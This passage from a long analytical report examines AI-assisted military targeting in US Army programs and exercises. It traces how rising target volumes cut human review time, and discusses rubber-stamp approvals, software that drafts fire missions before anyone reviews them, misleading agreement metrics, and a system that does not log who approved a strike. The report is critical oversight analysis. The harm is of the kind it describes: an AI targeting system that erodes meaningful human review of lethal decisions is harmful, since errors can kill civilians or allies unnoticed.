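For a cell of 20, however, 72 seconds per decision is a generous estimate. It assumes that targets arrive evenly and that nobody answers a call, waits for an image to load or works on anything else. If every reviewer is busy every second, the cell can never clear the backlog from a sudden cluster of detections. Keeping a fifth of everyone's time free to absorb such clusters would cut the 72 seconds to 58.

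An officer might reply that most of the 1,000 decisions would be easy dismissals, leaving plenty of time for the rest. One way to test this is to assume that each easy dismissal takes one person ten seconds and never reaches the commander.

| Easy dismissals per hour | Remaining cases | Staff time for each remaining case | Time for each if one commander approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 72 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
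| 500 | 500 | 2 minutes 14 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| 900 | 100 | 10 minutes 30 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 990 | 10 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 6 minutes |

If 900 of the decisions are easy dismissals, the reply works fairly well for the staff. They would have ten and a half minutes of combined effort for each remaining target, enough to open another video feed, search for people nearby and ask a colleague. The commander would have only 36 seconds per target and would have to rely on the staff's work, as commanders do with many decisions. Several officers with delegated authority could also share the approvals, and five of them would each have three minutes per target.

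But the reply holds only if most detections are obviously wrong, which is most likely when the algorithm is poor and flags sheds as well as launchers. As developers improve the algorithm, difficult cases replace the sheds in the queue. If the Army keeps its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, reviewers will then have less time for each difficult case.

The staff must also be able to recognize which cases are easy. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, published in February 2024, that a person checks every step that involves AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That may well be true of the errors her colleagues caught, but they could not have told her about the less obvious ones they missed.

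### "Accept, accept, accept"

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an officer, an Army artillery targeter, who was initially skeptical of Maven but later came around. He found himself repeatedly accepting potential targets rather than dismissing them, clicking "accept, accept, accept" as they came up on his screen, with little insight into why the software had flagged them.

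The story also appears in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes its description of an officer agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato". Neither GZERO Media nor Kraus names the officer or says when and where this happened.

Manson told Bloomberg a similar story in February 2024 about Joey Temple, a targeting officer with the Corps who had served five times in Iraq. Temple had refused even a demonstration of Maven, but he changed his mind in August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, when a Maven screen showed him people walking around the planes. He may or may not be the officer who clicked "accept". According to Manson, Temple still calls himself a skeptic and keeps asking whether the system is reliable.

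Three quick acceptances don't prove that anyone was careless. If the screen shows a column of tanks, an experienced targeter can recognize them in a second or two, and accepting each one is correct. He may also have been confirming only what the objects were, with other people deciding later whether to attack. But he had little to go on except the picture, and a person who clicks "accept" all day is in a poor position to spot a target he should reject. We would learn much more from the number of times he clicked "reject". If acceptance was the normal answer, his work belongs near the top of the table above, where few targets can be dismissed quickly to leave more time for the rest.

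According to GZERO Media, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* traces these figures to a WIRED extract from Manson's book and attributes them to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs much of Maven. It adds that the number was below 100 before Maven used computer vision.

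Hvylya writes that American forces went from "hitting" fewer than 100 targets a day to hitting 1,000, while GZERO uses the word "process". "Process" is the safer word, especially for the figure of 5,000 a day, because a target can go through the software without anyone firing at it, and Central Command reported hitting about 1,000 even in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Neither account gives the number of people who shared the work, so the time spent on each target can't be calculated. A rate of 5,000 a day averages 208 an hour, about a fifth of the rate in the Army's vision.

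Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models speed up the processes that allow a quick decision, but don't find targets by computer vision. If so, the fivefold rise came from the part of the chain where staff weigh up a target, not from better detection.

### How often the software is right

The most widely repeated comparison of people and Maven comes from Manson's February 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. Soldiers at the Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with closer to 60 percent for Maven. Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 percent when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when it was looking for a new type of object. A report on Ukraine repeated the numbers. Tech Brew later used them in its coverage of the Iran war, but described them as applying to objects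 in general, although they came from a test on tanks.

If the figures hold for 1,000 images of tanks, soldiers who examine each image themselves will identify 840 correctly, while soldiers who accept whatever Maven proposes will get 600. Reviewers who agree too quickly lose the 240 correct answers that human review adds. Bloomberg doesn't report how long the soldiers had for each image, but with only 3.6 seconds they would probably have scored below 84 percent.

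The 60 percent figure is also ambiguous. It could be the share of real tanks that Maven found, in which case it missed or mislabeled the other 40 percent, and some of those would never reach a reviewer. Or it could be the share of Maven's tank labels that were correct. In that case, if errors were independent, three accepted labels in a row would all be correct about one time in five.

A machine can help people even if it is less accurate than they are on average. Kraus recounts that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia, but during a live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. People and software seem to make different mistakes, so if the person looks carefully, the two together should catch more than either would alone.

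In late 2023, Central Command tested an AI recommendation engine in exercises and compared its choices with those made by people. Moore told Bloomberg that the software was often worse than people at choosing weapons and deciding which target to attack first, though she gave no numbers. The FIRESTORM team had not yet made such a comparison when it publicized FIRESTORM's speed. A reviewer who quickly accepted the recommendations of Central Command's software would often have ended up with a worse plan than an officer could have made.

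### The case for passing targets faster

Maven's supporters have a good argument for speed even without the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, because staff who no longer search images themselves have more time to judge targets, at least if the number of targets stays the same. Before Maven, Army staff who coordinated artillery fire had no easy access to satellite images. Mark Munsell, an NGA official who oversaw Maven, told Bloomberg that without it, a person would have to open an image, scan it, find everything in it and report the results to a commander.

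Cutting the delay also gives the commander fresher information, which makes for a better decision even if the review itself doesn't change. A truck moving at 30 km/h can be 370 km away after 743 minutes, but only 500 meters away after one. Old coordinates endanger civilians too, because the launcher may have left and a family car may have parked in its place.

Almost none of this gain requires a shorter review. Cogbill didn't break down the 743 minutes, but probably nobody spent hours deciding whether to fire at an inflatable tank. If the Corps had cut the pass to one minute and added five minutes for a second look, it would still have saved 99 percent of the original time.

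An army that uses the time it has saved to process more targets leaves its staff less time to check each one. A cell of 20 people has one person-hour for each target at 20 targets an hour, but only 72 person-seconds at 1,000 an hour. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether staff vet these decisions properly would require the military to share how long it spends on each one and how many sources it uses to check each target.

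The Corps' work for Ukraine in 2022 gives an idea of the pace in a real war. The Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, who did the firing. According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. That busiest day averages about 11 an hour, which is far below 1,000 an hour even allowing for the candidates that staff dismissed. With one officer on duty at a time to approve targets, each of the 267 could have had more than five minutes of review.

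## Ivy Sting and Ivy Mass: image recognition that starts a fire mission

In the first Scarlet Dragon shot, the system sent a message to the rocket launcher only after soldiers confirmed that the software had found a tank. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division tried a different order at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025. An image-recognition model processing drone video labeled an old vehicle on the range a tank, and according to the division's commander, that label generated the fire mission. Soldiers reviewed the information before the guns fired.

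The exercise, Ivy Sting 2, was part of the division's work on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's prototype for running a division's data, planning and artillery fire on shared commercial software. Five Ivy Stings, beginning in September 2025, led up to Ivy Mass, a division-wide exercise in May 2026, and then to Project Convergence Capstone 6 in July.

### From headquarters to the howitzer

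According to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike*, a target normally passes through four groups of staff before it reaches a howitzer. The strike cell, which combines intelligence and artillery staff, vets it by hand. A second cell manages the division's airspace and decides whether artillery or something else should attack the target. A third picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and a fire direction cell then handles the mission for the gun.

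The Army wants NGC2 to replace the separate computer systems behind these jobs with applications that share one set of data. In July 2025, Anduril, a drone and software maker, won a contract of nearly $100 million to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. At headquarters, Palantir's Target Workbench takes a target's location, tracks the target and allocates resources to it, according to *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*, an Anduril article reposted by Soldier Systems. For the guns, the Army uses the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), which it says it shifted from creating targets to working out the fire mission and sending it to the launcher. Anduril's network, Lattice Mesh, carries data between the two.

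The old handovers were slow, but at each one another person saw the target and had to act before it went further. The later cells weren't there to check what the target was, but an officer choosing a gun might still have questioned a request to fire on a barn.

Soldiers first fired a howitzer with AXS on September 15, 2025, during Ivy Sting 1, which did not use image recognition. Heininger (2025) reports in *‘It’s about lethal formations’* that the software had arrived only the night before. Anduril counts 26 live missions in that exercise and claims that crews using AXS were "digitally ready" in under 30 seconds. That figure measures how long a crew took to connect, not how long anyone looked at a target.

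Breaking Defense reports that a few days before the live firing, soldiers spent more than two hours troubleshooting a problem with how the Army's older artillery software, which dates from 1995, counts days. By contrast, the crew using AXS was online before it had finished digging in the howitzer.

Colonel Charles Brown, who commanded the division's artillery, argued that every second saved reduces the risk to his own soldiers. Officials concluded from the war in Ukraine that a unit has to move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. This is a good reason to connect the guns quickly but a weaker one to shorten the target check, because staff can often do much of the check before the guns stop and set up.

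### Who looked at the tank

The best source on Ivy Sting 2 is the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a call with reporters during the exercise. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that an observer on a hill and a drone were both watching the range. He said the drone's video went through the cloud to the recognition model, and "now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission". Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reported the same remark.

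*How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), an Anduril release carried by ASDNews, names the software. Models on Chariot, a platform made by Striveworks, classified the object as a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. A second Striveworks program, Sky Saber, then designated it hostile. The result went to the soldiers coordinating artillery fire, who "reviewed the information and made the call to strike".

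A New York Times reporter asked whether humans still always saw the target before the decision to fire. Ellis answered "Yep" and added that it was still early. The reviewers could check the drone's video, and the drone could stay up for 30 to 40 minutes, long enough for a second look. The observer on the hill could have given them a view that didn't depend on the model, though the transcript doesn't show whether anyone asked him to confirm the label. The reviewers were therefore well placed to catch a mistake, but there was little chance of one on that range because, as Ellis said, "we kind of know where that target is".

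The accounts differ on who made the decision, and when. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, writes that the models nominate targets and that the commander reviews the information and decides whether to order a fire mission. In Ellis's account, the mission starts earlier, with the label. Both could be right if the software drafts the mission and a person releases it. The word "generates" comes from a phone call from the back of an armored vehicle and may have been imprecise. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a gun fired without human approval.

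The published accounts don't explain how Sky Saber decided whether a tank was hostile. Recognizing a T-72 does not establish whose it is, since Russia and Ukraine have both used T-72s in the same war. A rule that every tank is hostile would have worked perfectly at Fort Carson, but in combat it would get allies killed.

Ellis acknowledged that the division had proved the concept against only one target. He said he looked forward to adding more and having the AI help tell them apart. When the reporter asked how much faster the model made the process and how well it had identified targets, Ellis said the process was faster but he had no figure, and he gave no accuracy rate.

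He also said that some cases "get kicked out for a human to decide on", while in others the model is very confident and a human then looks at the result. He was speaking loosely, but if the division organizes its reviews this way, people will spend most of their effort on cases where the model's confidence is low and will only glance at its confident mistakes, which are the kind ARI warned about for targeting software in an unfamiliar theater.

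### Why a wreck is a poor test

The team had spent the previous week training the models on what Ellis called "hulks", the old vehicles that the division's artillery shoots at. It then used the models to find a tank on the same range. Developers normally test a model on pictures it hasn't seen, because a model can do well on familiar pictures by memorizing them. A correct label at Fort Carson therefore doesn't show whether the model learned what a tank looks like or only learned one rusty shape and the ground around it.

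One correct label would also be very little evidence even if the wreck had been new to the model. A model that recognizes only one tank in 20 would pass a single trial 5 percent of the time. Flying over the same wreck again would add little evidence, because the model is likely to repeat its first result.

A model trained on wrecks may even learn to identify them as working tanks. Real battlefields are littered with burnt-out tanks, so such a model would send its reviewers many targets that are already destroyed. Each one they approve wastes ammunition and helps the enemy locate the guns.

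The range also had no other vehicles to mistake for a tank, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tanks and wrongly labels 2 percent of other vehicles as tanks. On a range with only ten tanks, it labels nine objects, all correctly. Along a road with ten tanks among 1,000 vehicles, it again labels nine tanks correctly, but it also labels about 20 trucks and tractors as tanks. Fewer than a third of its labels on the road are correct, so an officer who learned to trust the model on the range would be wrong to trust it there.

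ASDNews reports that at Ivy Sting 2 the same models compared images from before and after the strike to verify the hit. This check could show that the shells landed on the object, but it did not test the identification either. If the models had misclassified a truck as a tank, the check would probably record a destroyed tank.

The division can fairly reply that it was testing whether it could send a label from a drone to a gun, and a wreck is good enough for that. Training models locally also makes sense. Joseph Welch, the Army official leading NGC2, told reporters that much depends on terrain and environment, and he wanted soldiers to be able to adjust models in the field. In Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform*, Ellis said he hoped to train recognition models on data from his brigade at the southwest border. That footage presumably shows far more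 pickup trucks than tanks, which could help a model learn what to leave unlabeled. But against a real enemy, the division won't have a week to train a model on tanks left in the open.

Welch added that soldiers' responses to the recommendations are "a form of reinforcement training". If an officer carelessly approves a truck that the model has called a tank, the approval could therefore go back into training as evidence that the truck was a tank.

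### From deciding to objecting

An officer who starts with a picture has to find a reason to call the object a tank, while one who starts with a finished fire mission has to find a reason to stop it. If the picture is clear, both will probably reach the same answer. If it is blurred, both may lack a strong reason to decide either way, so only the second officer's target gets shelled.

The second officer must still give approval, but the work is closer to monitoring a system and intervening when something looks wrong. Objecting also takes more effort than agreeing, especially while the gun crews are waiting.

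Welch argued the opposite to the reporters. He said that even when the software proposes false targets, soldiers get through them faster because they aren't "searching everywhere" and can quickly reject the false ones. That is probably true when the false target is a shed or a shadow, but less likely when it is a civilian truck under a tarpaulin, which takes time to recognize. Soldiers who check only what the software flags also won't find what it missed. The ATLAS gunners had a similar problem when they tapped on that system's suggestions and lost track of their own search.

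One remedy would be for the software to wait to draft a fire mission until a person has named the object in the picture, ideally before seeing the model's label. Since drafting is almost instant, the only delay would be the time the person takes to look, and the Army says a person already does. Unlike a click on "approve," the reviewer's answer would also provide a second opinion on what the object is.

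The industry is moving toward software that completes more of a fire mission before an officer reviews it. SoldierMod describes a newer Striveworks product, Chariot Forge, that continuously checks targets against the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement, and also recommends weapons. *JP 3-60* places those checks in the step that involves the most deliberation. An officer who receives a mission from such a system would have to be ready to challenge how the software applied the rules as well as how it labeled the target. SoldierMod is relaying the company's claims, which indicate what Striveworks wants to build but are not evidence that the checks work.

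### From three guns to a division

The later Ivy Stings added more sources of targets. The U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026) dates that exercise to early February 2026. During it, an Army howitzer used Marine Corps data to fire at a target the Marines had supplied. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) rightly treats this as a success for cooperation between the services, but it also means that an Army officer may approve a target without knowing how carefully another service identified it.

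Anduril (2026) reports that in Ivy Sting 5 the network tripled to more than 65 connected computers and vehicles shared target tracks automatically. Sharing helps a reviewer when the reports come from different sensors, but five units reporting the same tank may all be relying on the same wrong label.

Ivy Mass involved two brigades, with a third in support, and a team playing the enemy used jamming and cyberattacks against the network. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) reports that every forward observer carried a device linked to the division's main system. Algorithms selected which of the device's data to send to the artillery's shared map and software, and a fire support officer sent the mission to the guns. That officer could follow the mission from beginning to end, which was presumably harder for the separate cells of the old system.

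One goal of Ivy Mass was to reduce the average time from sensor to decision, but Bailey and Walker give neither a starting figure nor a result. Sensor-to-decision time is a worse measure to reduce than the sensor-to-shooter time from Project Convergence 2020, because it ends at the decision, so the review makes up a larger share of it. If a fire support officer thinks for 30 seconds less, the measured time falls by the full 30 seconds.

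Two versions of an artillery officer's description of the plan for AXS differ by one word. In the version from DVIDS, the US military's media service, Captain Nicole Drago hopes to test "the sensor-to-shooter offensive digital kill chain". Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* has "autonomous" before "sensor-to-shooter". It isn't clear which version is the original. Bailey and Walker describe a fire support officer sending the missions at Ivy Mass, so "autonomous" at most described the passing of data.

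Capstone 6 took place at Fort Irwin, California, from July 20 to 29, 2026. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies. The troops whom reporters watched fired blanks, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 when their connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

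Even with blanks, Fort Irwin was a better place than the Fort Carson range to test a reviewer's judgment. The opposing force could hide and mislead, and friendly vehicles were moving through the same desert. The training center's instruments also record vehicle positions, so the Army could in principle compare every approved target with what was there.

The measurements the Army described were of speed. In DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, who works on NGC2 for the division, said the event let his team evaluate how quickly data moves across the network and how that helps commanders coordinate. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) later announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to other units and claimed that it lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gave no numbers. Ellis was more cautious in the same announcement,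 calling the system "functional but not optimized".

Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, said there that victory goes to the side that is fastest to sense a target, process the data and strike. This assumes that the target is real. Striking a decoy wastes a shell and shows the enemy where the gun is.

The Army is going ahead with NGC2. In October 2026 it awarded nine companies one-year contracts worth $93.6 million to build NGC2 applications, and it is delivering the software to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

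### A launcher with nobody aboard

Artillery soldiers from Fort Sill, Oklahoma, brought an experimental rocket launcher called DeepFires to Capstone 6. According to EIN Presswire's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, a small crew in one vehicle directed two robotic vehicles, the launcher and an ammunition carrier. The crew can stay kilometers away from the launcher, so an enemy who finds and destroys it doesn't kill them.

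The robots took over the dangerous work of positioning and resupplying the launcher. Tactical decisions stayed "entirely in the hands of the crew", according to EIN Presswire, which doesn't mention any software that chose targets or report that the launcher fired. On this evidence, the autonomy in DeepFires is limited to driving and resupply.

Rocket crews could rarely see their targets, so moving the crew away from the launcher doesn't weaken their check on the target's identity. But they can no longer see the launcher, so they depend on cameras to notice someone walking behind it. The larger change will come if the Army carries out its plan for one vehicle to control up to four launchers. If a section chief takes 30 seconds to check the data for one launcher, checking four missions that arrive together takes two minutes, or less if the chief checks each one less carefully. Staff Sergeant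 Baylee Hopper, a section chief in the unit, said the exercise would help determine "where our role lies".

### Who approved what

On September 5, 2025, ten days before the first AXS shot, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype, signed a memo on its security. The memo said "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing" and told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance, and the system didn't log what users did. ExecutiveGov also quotes a complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

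On that description, NGC2 could not have recorded who approved what. A single application or a soldier might have kept a separate record, but an investigator looking into a wrong strike could not have relied on the system for one. And if any user could open any application, even a record of an approval might not show that the person had the authority to give it.

The Army and the companies mostly argued that the memo was out of date. Anduril called it an "outdated snapshot" and said the concerns had already been addressed. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, which could be true even if the memo was right, because many of the flaws it listed were in other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing the risks. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity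 deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also reports that the Army had reduced several of the risks. In the Reuters report, neither the Army nor the companies say that NGC2 now logs its users' actions.

The 2026 security work that Axios describes is mostly about software. Teams scan applications continuously, and in one recent test the monitoring tools automatically isolated an application that was behaving oddly. This protects reviewers from tampered data but doesn't record what they did. Soldiers had also complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves, so the vendors let them log in once, which may make approvals harder to trace. If soldiers then share a tablet, a log would show whose account approved a target, but not necessarily who tapped the screen.

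No published account of the Ivy Stings, Ivy Mass or Capstone 6 gives the number of missions that reviewers rejected or the time they spent on each one. Welch's remark that soldiers can quickly reject false targets suggests that they rejected some, but he gave no number. A count of zero would be alarming for Capstone 6, which involved thousands of soldiers and an enemy trying to deceive them, but it would mean little for Ivy Sting 2, where the division had one target and roughly knew its location.

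## Dynamic Front and African Lion 2026: speed and volume in multinational exercises

A war in Europe would involve many armies using different software. In January and February 2026, troops from 23 NATO nations practiced passing targets to one another in Dynamic Front 26, an exercise spread across nine training areas in five countries. The 56th Multidomain Command Europe, the US Army's senior headquarters for long-range fire on the continent, led the exercise. The command's officers took questions from reporters on February 12, and the Army's transcript, Wright's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (2026), is the fullest source on what they want AI to do.

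### Where the 1,500 comes from

Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, who heads the command, set two goals for every 24 hours of a large war. His forces should be able to defeat 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and attack drones, and "develop, maintain custody, and pass a minimum of 1,500 targets". Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) explains that maintaining custody means tracking a target continuously so that nobody loses or misidentifies it as information about it moves between headquarters and firing units.

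Defense One's *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (2026) describes the second goal as being able to fire on 1,500 targets. Carpenter himself did not speak of firing, but his deputy, Colonel Jeff Pickler, said the Army needed to "prosecute" the targets, which in military usage means to attack them. If the goal is only to pass that many targets along, someone further down the chain can still refuse some of them.

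When a reporter asked how the command had arrived at its numbers, Carpenter said the figure of 600 to 1,200 came from what Russia has launched at Ukraine. The 1,500 is a goal the Army set because it wants "dominance" rather than parity, and it comes on top of the targets in air attack plans that commanders have already approved. The Army therefore chose the volume that it says people can't handle, and it could choose a lower one if careful review required it. Carpenter would probably answer that slowing down also carries a risk, because every launcher left standing can fire again the next day.

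Pickler also commands the 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, which is building software to find and develop these targets. It is unclear how much the software did at Dynamic Front. Troops used it to take in and sort data, according to Business News Orange County's *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. But Pickler said it was still in beta, and Carpenter told reporters that this was not one of the exercises in which his command experiments. Defense Daily's *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise* (2026) adds that the thousands of threats and targets processed each day were simulated. Crews did fire live rounds during the exercise.

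Four months earlier, Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) had reported that Army leaders considered the technology nowhere near ready to tell soldiers where to aim. Pickler said his team's software had been "actually pretty successful" after some retooling, but he gave no results.

### What is beyond the human scope

Pickler told the reporters that processing 1,500 targets a day is "beyond the human scope". That is an average of one target every 58 seconds, or about a sixteenth of the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hope Maven will make possible. A cell with 20 people on duty at all times would have 19 minutes of combined staff time for each target, and five officers sharing the approvals would each have almost five minutes. Targets would arrive in clusters, so reviewers would have less time in practice, but people could plausibly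 review 1,500 targets a day.

Finding targets is much harder. If an analyst needed two hours of searching and reading to develop each target, 1,500 targets a day would take 3,000 hours of work, or 125 analysts on duty at all times. Pickler is probably right that no headquarters could hold enough people to read everything its sensors collect. That is a good reason to automate the search, but less of a reason to automate the checking of targets once they are found.

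After the roundtable, Pickler gave an example of what he thinks the software does best. It might connect shipping reports, a local power outage and a fertilizer delivery, and suggest that someone was fueling missiles. Analysts could take months to make the same link, he said, because people can't hold that many sources in memory.

That would be valuable, but the resulting targets would be harder to review than a box around a tank. The reviewer can read the three reports in a few minutes, but judging whether they mean anything takes longer, because farms also receive fertilizer and power cuts are common in wartime. The reviewer also needs to know how many other combinations the software checked. A thousand reports contain about 166 million possible groups of three. If only one group in a million looked suspicious by coincidence, the software would still present the reviewer with about 166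 false leads.

### Agreement with a room of analysts

When a reporter asked how the team trains the software, Pickler said that humans remain in the loop at "a number of steps" to check its work. He said the goal is for the software and a room of analysts, given the same 100 target sets, to agree on 90 to 95 percent of them. He didn't give the current rate or say whether agreeing means naming the same object, giving it the same priority or choosing the same weapon.

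At 1,500 targets a day, counting each target set as one target, a disagreement rate of 5 to 10 percent would leave 75 to 150 cases a day to resolve. At 20 minutes per case, resolving them would keep one or two people busy around the clock.

In a war, nothing would mark the 75 to 150 targets a day on which analysts would disagree with the software. Analysts can find a disagreement only by working through the target themselves, and the software is meant to spare them from doing that 1,500 times a day. The Army could check roughly whether the agreement rate was holding up by having analysts redo a random 100 targets each day without seeing the software's answers. If they agreed with the software on 90 of the 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent, which means between 80 and 260 disagreements a day.

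Agreement is also different from accuracy. Soldiers at the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 percent of the time. Software that gave the same yes-or-no answer as those soldiers in 95 percent of cases could be right anywhere from 79 to 89 percent of the time, depending on who was right when they differed.

Programs with the same agreement rate can also make very different mistakes. Suppose analysts review 100 candidates, correctly accepting 92 and rejecting eight, and two programs then review the same candidates.

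| Program | What it does | Agreement with analysts | Errors at 1,500 candidates a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts everything | 92% | 120 false targets accepted |
| B | Rejects the eight false targets and eight real ones | 92% | 120 real targets missed |

Both programs meet Pickler's goal, but program A does so without examining anything. Statisticians guard against this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Program A scores zero because any program that always says yes would agree with these analysts 92 percent of the time. Program B scores 0.63. But kappa counts all errors equally, whether the eight false targets are sheds or ambulances.

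What the Army does after reaching 90 or 95 percent agreement matters more than the number. Pickler said the aim for next year's exercise was to be "fully automated in a lot of these processes", but did not say which ones. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine at CSIS, told Army Times that "for now, nobody is talking about delegating decision-making to AI" and that automation would spare soldiers from tracking 600 objects on one screen. The two remarks are compatible if the Army automates tracking and sorting but keeps people at the approval step. But if it drops the intermediate checks because the agreement rate is high, the final approver will no longer have people catching mistakes earlier in the process.

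### When the analysts have seen the answer

The test Pickler described is fair if the analysts work separately from the software. But the people who check the software's work at each step see its answer before giving their own. If the Army counted their approvals as agreement, the agreement rate would rise even if the software got no better.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how large this effect can be. In the experiment, 410 people made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective labeling tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions made people more confident and shifted their labels toward the model's, but didn't make them faster. The researchers then graded the same model against two sets of labels, one from people who had seen its suggestions and one from people who had worked unaided. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines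 the share of correct cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. On some labels, the model's score was as much as 0.56 higher when it was graded against the people who had seen its suggestions.

Those tasks had no single correct answer, unlike deciding whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that does have correct answers, asking 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. People skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it.

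Neither group consisted of intelligence analysts, who are trained and know that a mistake can kill someone. But it is easy to imagine extra work having a similar effect on analysts in a command post at 4 a.m. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, they will approve some bad targets they would otherwise have rejected. The officers at the roundtable didn't describe what an analyst has to do to reject a target.

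Hiding the software's answer from the analysts wouldn't expose errors in the target set, because the analysts and the software in Pickler's test would work from the same records. If one record in 20 gives the position of a launcher that has since driven away, a program and an analyst that read every record correctly will still both direct fire at an empty field. They would agree on all 1,500 targets that day and be wrong about 75. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help, since they would read the same records.

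An enemy can create this problem on purpose with decoys. Carpenter wants the Army to buy decoy drones, "things that we want them to hit", so that the enemy wastes fire on them instead of hitting American sensors and weapons. Russia can build decoys too, and a good one would lead the software and every analyst who looked at the feed to make the same mistake. The shared tracks in Ivy Sting 5 already created a risk that one false report would look like several, and Dynamic Front added to that risk by connecting six national networks.

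The remedy is to check the software's answers and the analysts' answers separately against what was really there. The command was well placed to do this at Dynamic Front, including for planted decoys and out-of-date positions, because the targets were simulated. None of the officers mentioned doing so.

### V Corps and Project Talon

V Corps, which commands US Army troops in Europe, has compared people with software and treated the differences between them as useful. *AI in Corps Targeting*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, describes a May 2025 trial in which the corps's 41st Field Artillery Brigade used CamoGPT, an Army language model on a classified network. Over a five-day training cycle, planners and the model each drew up plans for artillery and rocket strikes from the same information.

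The model produced its plans in under five minutes. The plans exposed gaps in the planned surveillance, errors in the order of strikes and supply limits that a hurried staff might have overlooked. The human planners were better at coordinating with ground troops, deceiving the enemy and judging context. The model couldn't analyze terrain or interpret what the commander wanted, and it did poorly with disorganized inputs.

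If the model had been scored on its agreement with the planners, it would have lost points for every gap it found that they had missed. Maxwell and colleagues consider finding those gaps one of the main benefits of the trial. The comparison worked because the staff had their own plan to compare with the model's, and it will stop working if they start from the model's plan to save time. The officers recommend something close to that, in which the model writes a first draft and planners refine it.

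In March 2026 the same brigade used a different system in a V Corps program called Project Talon. In the brigade's operations center, the software combines data from many sources and recommends targets. Blanco (2026) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that the software "drastically" shortens the time from sensor to shooter, but gives no figure.

Blanco also writes that a "robust training program ensures" that a soldier always makes the final decision. Training is a weaker guarantee than the palm switch that an ATLAS gunner had to hold down, because a tired or rushed crew can fail to follow its training. Talon's software may have a similar lock, but he credits only the training.

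V Corps also used Maven in a large simulated exercise that month. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst on the corps staff, warned in Blanco's *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026) that AI tools must match how a unit works, with defined inputs and instructions, or they risk producing outputs that are "inconsistent or not actionable". A reviewer can notice inconsistent answers, but a badly defined input could also lead a program to make the same mistake every time, which would make it look reliable.

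### Three minutes in Morocco

African Lion, the largest US-led exercise in Africa, ran from April 20 to May 8, 2026. CBS News reporters watched troops practice in southern Morocco while dozens of people in an operations center in Agadir, hundreds of miles away, used Maven to coordinate them. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero described one decision in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," he said. "We did it in three minutes." In that drill, a person approved the target and then ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

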